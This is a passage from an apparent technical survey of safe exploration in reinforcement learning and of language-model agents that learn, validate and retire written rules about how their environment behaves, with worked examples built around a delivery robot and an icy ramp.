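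To check this, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, v might be its energy. If every step from every state below a certain level of v reduces v further, the system stays below that level and eventually reaches the target. The agent does not know exactly where a step will lead, so it requires the decrease even for the worst plausible outcome:

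v(μ) + Lβσ < v(s) − m.

Here μ is the predicted next state and σ is its epistemic uncertainty. The factor β sets the width of the confidence interval, and L limits how fast v can change. Since the agent checks only a grid of states, the margin m accounts for the states in between. Suppose v is 10 at the current state and 8 at the predicted next state, and the margin is 0.3. If Lβσ is 1.5, the worst plausible value is 9.5, which is below 10 − 0.3 = 9.7, so the action passes. If Lβσ is 2, the worst plausible value is 10, so the action fails.

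The agent repeats four steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to its data.
2. It finds all combinations of state and action that pass the test.
3. It chooses the policy with the largest region in which every action passes.
4. It tries an informative action within that region, from which the policy can still bring the system back.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every region that the agent calculates to be safe for its policy is safe. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and change smoothly from state to state, that the model's confidence intervals are valid, and that the designer supplies a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe near the target. In the experiments, the agent improved a neural-network policy for a simulated pendulum without letting it fall. The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional pendulum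 needs 10,000 grid points, while a walking robot with 17 dimensions would need 10³⁴.

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that earlier work on safe exploration in discrete problems, including robust Markov decision processes, requires an accurate probabilistic model from the start.

### ActSafe

ActSafe keeps a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. The designer supplies at least one policy that meets the cost limit. For any other policy, the agent calculates the highest expected cost under any model consistent with its data. The policy is safe to try if this cost is within the limit. In the theoretical version, a policy can also join the set if it behaves similarly enough to a safe policy whose cost is below the limit.

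The algorithm has two phases. In the expansion phase, the agent ignores the task and runs the safe policy whose path goes through the most uncertain states and actions. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that it can cross the ramp safely at 0.2 metres per second. Crossing at that speed gives it data that reduce its uncertainty about slightly higher speeds. Once the worst-case cost at 0.25 metres per second falls within the budget, it can try that speed too. In the second phase, which starts after a fixed number of episodes, the agent maximizes its reward within the enlarged set of safe policies. An agent that maximized reward from the start might never collect the data it needs to show that the best policy is safe.

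As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, although the actual cost of an episode may exceed it. The agent also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. However, the bound on the number of episodes needed to find this policy grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length. The proof assumes smooth dynamics that do not change, normally distributed noise, a known cost function, a safe initial policy and valid confidence intervals.

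ActSafe used Gaussian processes for small problems. On a simulated pendulum with a speed limit, the budget for violations was zero, so even a limit on the average allowed none. ActSafe never broke the speed limit while it learned. A version that planned with the mean prediction and ignored uncertainty broke it, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. Both earned more reward than ActSafe afterwards.

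For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of latent world models. Searching for the worst model would be too difficult, so the agent adds the ensemble's disagreement σ to the cost and keeps the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖]

within the budget. This reverses the bonus in SOMBRL, which adds the same kind of uncertainty to the reward. In the expansion phase, ActSafe does both, so it seeks out uncertainty as long as the penalized cost leaves room for it. The researchers tune λ by hand, and nothing ensures that the ensemble is well calibrated, so the guarantee does not carry over to this version.

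In Safety Gym, this version violated the cost limit far less than the other methods compared. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier safe method that uses a world model. In three harder tasks, where rewards were rare, it exceeded the limit only once. But these results come after a 200,000-step warm-up in which the agent collected data without having to be safe. The reported cost is also an average over 50 episodes, which can hide a single episode with a very high cost.

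### A learned safety filter

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. This separates safety from the task, because the control policy can output any action. But the filter has to look further ahead than the next step. A walking robot that has jumped too hard will exceed its height limit whatever it does in the air, so the filter has to intervene before the robot leaves the ground.

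Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learns such a filter inside the agent's own model. In each state, the filter separates permitted from forbidden actions with a straight boundary, such as a limit on the force a motor may apply. If the control policy proposes a forbidden action, the robot carries out the closest permitted one.

The filter trains by reinforcement learning on Infoprop rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every simulated step on which the robot stays safe and the model's predictions stay sufficiently certain. It receives −100 for a failure or for an action whose outcome the model cannot predict with enough certainty. A small penalty for restrictive boundaries keeps the filter from blocking more than necessary. Its value in a state, which ranges from −100 to 100, gives a lower bound on the average number of steps the robot will stay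 safe in the model. A value of 90 implies at least 298 steps, and a value of 0 implies at least 69.

The agent then trains its control policy with the filter in place and uses the real data it collects to retrain the model. Retraining usually enlarges the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more actions. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the researchers compared five successive models from one training run against the simulator. In every case they checked, the one-step error was below 0.01 wherever the model counted as certain.

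Over ten runs on each of two simulated tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, which included two earlier safe ones. The tasks were CartPole, where the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track, and a two-legged walker. In CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest rewards on CartPole and about matched the best on the walker, but an agent without safety measures earned more on both tasks.

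These counts leave out failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. It took 30,000 steps for CartPole and four million for the walker, 100 times as many as the walker then collected in each round of filtered training. The other methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but a physical robot could fall many times in four million steps.

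Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR offers no rigorous guarantee, because it learns its filter from samples. They also describe UPSi, a filter that plans at every step rather than being learned. Before the robot takes an action, UPSi checks whether it could still find a safe sequence of actions afterwards, and changes the action if not. UPSi calculates which states the robot might reach given the ensemble's uncertainty, and adds a constraint that the robot stay in well-understood states. A simplified version of UPSi substantially reduced failures during training.

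### What a change does to the guarantees

None of these guarantees covers a change in the dynamics, and some of the methods are poorly suited to detecting one. Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so that an action once judged safe is never later judged unsafe. This is sensible when the dynamics are fixed, because every interval should contain the same true value. But suppose old data put the robot's average slide on the ramp between 9 and 11 cm, and ice then raises it to 12 cm. If new data give an interval from 10.5 to 14 cm, the intersection runs from 10.5 to 11 cm, which is narrower than either interval and excludes the true value.

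The theoretical version of ActSafe also intersects its sets of plausible models, and it never removes a policy from the safe set. The practical version recalculates the worst-case cost from its current model, so it can stop treating a policy as safe, but only once the model reflects the change in dynamics. Dyna-SAuR treats familiar regions as safe to enter if its ensemble predicts no failure there, even when those predictions are out of date. Retraining its filter takes about 40 minutes for CartPole and seven hours for the walker.

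As and colleagues trained ActSafe in a simulated navigation task for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor gearing or the damping of the floor. With its penalty for uncertainty and a cautious optimizer, the agent generally stayed within its cost limit as it adapted. Without them, it did not always stay within the limit. The penalty sometimes reduced its reward. The experiment had five runs per setting and tested two kinds of change, so it shows that allowing for uncertainty can help an agent stay within its cost limit after some changes, but not how large those changes can be.

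### Widening the sets with age

A more direct response is to widen the set of plausible models as the data get older. The drift term in the error bound by Iten and colleagues has this effect. It did not change which policy looked best, but it matters for safety because the agent compares each policy's cost with a fixed budget. If the possible drift alone could use up the budget, the agent cannot show that any policy is safe. In their bound on a policy's return, the drift term also grows with the square of the episode length, so long tasks are especially hard to certify.

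The ramp shows how demanding this is. Suppose p can change by at most d per crossing, and the robot estimates it from its last W crossings. Allowing for the lag of the window, the lower bound becomes

p̂ − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2W)) − Wd/2.

With a success rate of 95%, the best window keeps this bound above 0.9 only if d is below about 0.00002, or 0.02 per 1,000 crossings. If the ramp might wear any faster, the cautious robot never uses it. If the ramp can ice over in one night, even a much larger allowance for gradual drift is too small.

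An optimistic agent such as Dyna-Q+ gives an action a larger bonus the longer it goes untried, whereas a cautious agent that plans for the worst case finds the action increasingly unattractive. A cautious robot that stops using the ramp therefore has less and less reason to return, even as its information about the ramp becomes more outdated.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

An agent can also switch to a fallback controller when its predictions start to fail. The fallback need not perform well, but it must stay safe after the change that made the model wrong. For the delivery robot, taking the corridor is a good fallback because it avoids the ice on the ramp. Crossing the ramp slowly would be a poor choice, even if it was the robot's original safe policy, because slow crossings may fail on ice too. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that some earlier methods assume a backup policy that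 is safe everywhere, and that it is unclear how to find one.

The robot also has to switch while it can still reach the fallback. If one fall can destroy it, a CUSUM test that counts falls raises its alarm too late. A test on a measurement that changes before the robot falls works much better. Suppose the robot's wheels slip by 10 cm on average at the foot of a dry ramp and by 20 cm on ice, with a standard deviation of 3 cm in both cases. On ice, a CUSUM test on the slip, again with a threshold of 4, raises an alarm at the first reading about 68% of the time. On a dry ramp, the first reading triggers a false alarm only about once in 500 times. The robot is still at the bottom when it takes this reading, so it can turn back and use the corridor.

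### Limiting exploratory tests

Once the robot has switched to the corridor, it has to risk the ramp again to find out whether the ice has melted. A designer can limit the expected harm from these tests. If the limit is one fall per 1,000 deliveries and p could still be as low as 0.6, each test causes up to 0.4 falls on average, so the robot may test the ramp once every 400 deliveries. Unlike the Dyna-Q+ bonus, this limit does not increase just because time has passed.

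Such a limit can make relearning extremely slow. If the robot discards its old data and requires the Hoeffding bound to exceed 0.9 again, it needs 185 successful crossings in a row, which takes 74,000 deliveries at one test every 400. The robot can speed this up by raising its worst plausible value of p as successes accumulate, which lets it test more often.

If a fall would destroy the robot, a budget of less than one fall allows full crossings only when their worst-case risk is tiny. The robot can still start with tests it can undo, such as driving its front wheels onto the foot of the ramp and measuring how far they slip. If the grip is good, it can try the next metre, as long as it could still back down from there. This is the expansion strategy of the safe-set methods. After each change, the robot has to start it again from actions that are still safe under the new conditions.

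## Language-model agents that keep outcome beliefs as written rules

After each change in its environment, an agent has to find out again what its actions do. An agent built on a large language model can write down what it finds. The language model already has general knowledge from its training text, for example that ice is slippery or that a red key probably opens a red door. This knowledge is in the model's weights, which stay fixed while the agent works. The agent adds rules about its own environment, in the form

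if condition C holds, action A produces outcome Y.

A delivery robot controlled by a language model might write the rule "If there was frost overnight, crossing the ramp ends in a fall." The language model's weights and the written rules together serve as the robot's transition model. The language model predicts what an action will do, and the rules are either included in its prompt or run as code that can overrule its prediction.

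### Rules, counts and weights

A person can read a written rule and correct it without changing the others, which is hard to do with a neural network's shared weights. A rule can also cover many situations, such as the effect of frost on every ramp in a building, where a table would need separate counts for each ramp.

Because a written rule applies to many situations, a mistake in it does more harm. Suppose the robot falls on a ramp because of a loose wheel and writes down that ramps are dangerous. It then avoids every ramp in the building, not just the one where it fell.

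These rules usually leave out probabilities too. "The ramp works when it is dry" could describe a success rate of 0.95 or 0.85, but at 0.85 the corridor would be better.

### WALL-E

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, use a language model as the world model for model-predictive control and correct it with rules. Learning proceeds in rounds, each with five steps:

1. A program compares the predicted result of each action, success or failure, with the actual one.
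2. A language model reads the recorded trajectories and writes new rules.
3. It revises or drops rules that conflict with the trajectories.
4. It translates the rules into code.
5. A program tests the coded rules on the recorded transitions and discards any that make a wrong prediction. From the rest, it selects a small set that corrects as many of the language model's errors as possible.

In the video game Minecraft, WALL-E learned that mining fails if the tool does not suit the material. With neither rules nor a world model, the agent completed 37% of the test tasks. Adding the language model as a world model, to simulate actions in advance, raised this only to 38%. The agent completed 61% with rules but no world model, and 69% with rules in the world model. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rules.

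The game's mechanics stayed fixed, and the rules stopped changing after four rounds. Strict pruning suits an environment with fixed mechanics, but not one where a ramp ices over. If the record contains crossings from before and after the ramp iced over, step 5 discards both "the ramp works" and "the ramp fails", unless the language model finds a condition that separates the two periods. The successor, *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), also learns by comparing explored trajectories with predicted ones, without retraining the language model.

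### WorldEvolver

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reserves its highest level for world models that revise themselves using evidence gathered during use and keep the corrections as reusable assets, such as rules or tests. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such system, WorldEvolver, which starts with an empty memory and updates it after every action.

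WorldEvolver's memory has two parts, one for past transitions and one for rules. Before predicting the result of an action, WorldEvolver retrieves the five transitions with the most similar actions. To check a prediction, it breaks the predicted and actual observations into simple facts, such as "apple 1 is in fridge 1". If the facts differ, a language model writes a rule to explain the mismatch. The agent sees a prediction only if the language model gave its words a high enough average probability.

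WorldEvolver starts using a new rule after a single mismatch and gives it an evidence score of 1. Each later confirmation raises the score by 1/M and each contradiction lowers it by 1/M, where M is the number of stored rules. The rule stays in the prompt while its score is positive. With 50 stored rules, a new rule drops out once it has 50 more contradictions than confirmations. If it first collects 50 confirmations, it then takes 100 contradictions to remove it. Like a table of counts, WorldEvolver is slow to abandon a rule that was correct for a long time.

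Stored transitions improved predictions more than rules did. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one language model predicted 3.6% of observations exactly without memory, 7.5% with rules, 47.2% with transitions and 52.9% with both. Better predictions did not always lead to better decisions. Adding the world model helped the agent solve more tasks in all four settings with the smaller of two language models, but in only two with the stronger model. Clearing the memory before each task made predictions much worse but reduced task success by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction makes the agent fail a task only if it leads to an action that the agent cannot correct afterwards. The WorldEvolver experiments did not include an environment whose dynamics changed.

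### How EvoBelief tests a rule

In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an agent having a rule and being allowed to act on it. A new rule is only a hypothesis. The agent forms one when an outcome contradicts the language model's prediction, or when the answer to an open question would change its next action. Since a surprise can have several explanations, the agent may keep rival hypotheses. After a fall, the delivery robot might consider frost, a heavy parcel and a worn wheel as possible causes.

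Passive evidence comes from ordinary work. If the robot later tries to carry a light parcel across on a frosty morning, the frost hypothesis predicts that it will fall and the parcel hypothesis predicts that it will arrive, so the outcome helps to decide between them. An outcome that every rival hypothesis predicts doesn't favor any of them over the others.

The agent can also run an experiment, which uses some of the task's allowed steps. It does so only if the test is feasible, no validated rule or available observation already answers the question, and at least two plausible results would lead to different next actions. It decides in advance which results would support or refute each hypothesis. If the required condition was not clearly present or the result is ambiguous, the test counts neither for nor against any hypothesis.

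A rule can guide plans only if it has support from enough separate episodes, different sets of objects, and independent tests. The designers set these thresholds before the benchmark runs. For rules that carry over between episodes, they required support from at least two episodes and two sets of objects. At least one piece of support must be independent of any decision that the rule influenced. The event that suggested the rule is never enough by itself, and all the readings from one experiment count as a single test.

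In ALFWorld, for example, the agent formed a rule from a loaf of bread in task 74 that an object cools only if the agent is holding it at the open fridge. A lettuce in task 76 supported the rule. Because of this rule, the agent in task 79 carried a mug to the fridge before trying to cool it, and finished in ten decisions. An agent without the rule tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never completed the task.

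Program code checks whether a validated rule applies. If it does, the rule can change an action's predicted outcome, block the action, or combine with other rules into a short plan. The language model that proposes actions never receives the rules as input. When an action succeeds because of a rule, the agent records the success but does not count it as independent support for that rule, so the rule cannot keep gaining support from its own use.

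### How a rule loses its place

After a counterexample, the agent first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If falls happen only on frosty mornings, for example, the robot can keep the rule that the ramp works in the afternoon. If the remaining evidence no longer meets the thresholds, the agent demotes the rule, which means it stops using the rule to plan but may restore it later. If repeated counterexamples leave no supporting evidence, the agent retires the rule.

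In one traced run, two refutations in different episodes were enough to override all the earlier support for a rule. With such a policy, a rule with 1,000 old confirmations is overturned as quickly as one with two, which avoids the long delay of plain counting.

The policy works well when outcomes are deterministic. On a good ramp with a success rate of 0.95, the robot falls about twice in every 40 crossings, so it would keep retiring a useful rule. On ice with a success rate of 0.6, the first two crossings both succeed 36% of the time, so the robot could validate a dangerous rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random environments call for statistical tests instead of a fixed number of supporting observations.

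### The key that stops working

The main test of change uses MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent has 24 steps to find the right key out of three, open a locked door and lift a box in the room behind it. The red key matches the door but never works. The blue key works in episodes 1 to 20 and the green key in episodes 21 to 40, and the agent gets no signal of the switch.

The tasks fall into three families. In the shut-door family, the agent can lift the box only if the door is shut and its hands are empty, so it has to close the door behind it and drop the key. In the two-stage family, the key unlocks the door but doesn't open it, and the agent has to put the key down before opening the door. The control family has no extra requirements like these. The frozen model in the table uses the same language model for proposals and predictions, but no learned rules.

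| Family | Episodes | EvoBelief | WorldEvolver | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut door | 1–20 | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Shut door | 21–40 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-stage door | 1–20 | 78% | 7% | 2% |
| Two-stage door | 21–40 | 82% | 17% | 0% |
| Control | 1–20 | 83% | 20% | 48% |
| Control | 21–40 | 78% | 27% | 50% |

Each figure covers 60 episodes from three runs. The increase from 62% to 95% reflects learning during the first half. The requirement to shut the door never changed, so after episode 20 the agent only had to relearn which key to use. In the control family, where the key was the only thing to discover, success fell slightly.

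In one run from the shut-door family, for example, an experiment in episode 5 validated a rule that the blue key opens the door, but the rule ignored the state of the door, and the agent retired it within three decisions. A more precise rule from episode 6 guided the agent's plans until episode 20. When this rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, the agent set aside the old evidence. The agent succeeded again in episode 24 using experiments and the language model's proposals, and it validated a rule for the green key in episode 26.

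The frozen model's near-zero scores are partly due to the test's design. In the first two families, the solution contradicts what a language model predicts, and 24 steps are too few to find it by chance. The control is a fairer comparison, where EvoBelief leads by about 32 percentage points.

The figures for the first two families also come from layouts that the researchers used while developing the method. EvoBelief's overall success in these families was 79% on those layouts and 70% on new ones, where the frozen model's was 1%. EvoBelief reached 81% when the researchers also renamed all the colours and rooms, so the rules did not depend on familiar names.

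### Which parts of EvoBelief matter

The researchers removed parts of the system in the two harder families, using 240 episodes for each version:

| Layouts | Version | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No learned rules | 1% | 0% |
| Development | No experiments | 1% | 0% |
| Development | Full system | 70% | 88% |
| Separate set | Rules never guide actions | 50% | 64% |
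| Separate set | No validation thresholds | 67% | 70% |
| Separate set | Full system | 62% | 78% |

Without experiments, the important rules never gained independent support. Experiments also helped the agent directly, since testing keys and doors often brought it close to the goal. Even when the rules could not guide any action, it solved 57% of the episodes. Acting on the rules added about 12 percentage points. Much of the agent's lead over the frozen model therefore comes from active exploration.

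Removing the validation thresholds lowered overall success only from 70% to 68%. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that MiniGrid is deterministic. The thresholds are meant to guard against misleading evidence, and this test contained little of it.

Experiments took up about 4.4 of the 24 steps per episode on average. EvoBelief still made fewer calls to the language model than the frozen agent, 98 per episode compared with 178, because it finished sooner. The researchers suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments.

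### Results in other text environments

All four of EvoBelief's test environments present the world as text. In ALFWorld, with the language model GPT-5.4, EvoBelief solved 76% of 134 unseen tasks, compared with 62% for WorldEvolver and 45% for the frozen model. When the researchers gave every agent a memory of past transitions, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver shrank to five percentage points (77% against 72%), a difference that could be due to chance. Rules and stored examples can thus partly replace each other. More than 80% of the decisions that used a validated rule were in a different type of task from the one where the agent had validated it, so a wrong rule could have spread just as widely.

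In a simulated reactor laboratory, the agent has to find an equation that links a property of a crystal to the reactor's resonance frequency. EvoBelief solved 17 of 24 instances, and the three other agents solved none. EvoBelief failed to validate an equation in any of the five instances where the relevant measurement contained random background radiation.

In another test, the agent had to learn which soil nutrients make a seed grow. An early version of EvoBelief treated a lack of growth as a counterexample and retired a correct rule, but growth also required a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether one was there. That version completed none of its six trial instances. The revised version counts a lack of growth only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. It completed 19 of 24 new instances.

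### Outdated text in other agents

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured the harm from outdated written memories in FrozenLake, a grid of ice with deadly holes. The agent had one sentence in memory for each of the 64 cells, such as a note that the cell was safe. In one setting, about 14% of the notes were wrong because the grid had changed. The agent could also see the complete current grid.

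With GPT-4o, an older language model, the agent died in 28.0% of episodes without memory and in 74.4% with the outdated notes. It often followed a note into a hole visible in its current observation. When the model first compared the notes with the grid and removed those that disagreed, deaths fell to 31.6% of episodes, still no better than with no memory. This check works only if the model can recognize the conflict. Several models did this reliably when they read the grid as text, but some failed badly when they saw the same grid as an image.

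Updating a memory does not ensure that the agent uses it. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 scenarios in which new information made an earlier memory invalid. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in a user's question and had trouble recognizing that one change can invalidate several related memories. For example, if the corridor closes, a note that it is the quickest way to the laboratory is wrong too. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this by recording which memories depend on which and passing changes along the links. Its benchmark supplies the initial links, so the results do not show whether an agent could find them itself.

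Evidence from commercial use is mostly anecdotal. Amazon said one of several recent incidents on its website and app involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents. Amazon disputes this account and says AI-written code caused none of the incidents. In the incident Amazon acknowledges, the outdated information was in a wiki rather than in rules the tool had learned, and a person acted on the advice.

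### Checking a belief before acting on it

An agent can also check its beliefs before they cause a mistake. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, study this with EnvProbe, which gives an agent a limited number of probes. Each probe reveals the current value of one belief, such as whether a door is locked, and takes up a step the agent could have used for its task.

Before each action, EnvProbe gives every belief a priority:

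priority = importance to the task + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + reported uncertainty.

Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The agent checks the highest-priority belief if its total exceeds a threshold and the agent has probes left. The term for elapsed time stops growing after ten steps, whereas the exploration bonus in Dyna-Q+ has no cap.

In a simulated environment where tools depended on one another, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when it chose its probes, compared with 31% when it probed at regular intervals. In two spatial environments, the figures were 34% and 30%. Because the agent probed in both conditions, these comparisons show the benefit of choosing probes well, not the benefit of probing itself. In another comparison in the spatial environments, an agent that never probed ended with 39% correct beliefs, while one that checked whatever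 it reported being least sure of ended with 35%. An agent that relies on its reported uncertainty misses wrong beliefs that it holds confidently, and outdated beliefs are often held this way.

More accurate beliefs did not always help with the task. When Song and Cai removed reported uncertainty from the formula, the share of correct beliefs in the tool environment rose from 43% to 49%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Probing can use up the steps the agent needs to finish the task. In their experiments, Song and Cai also assume that one probe reveals the truth, which is reasonable for a locked door but not for a ramp with random outcomes.
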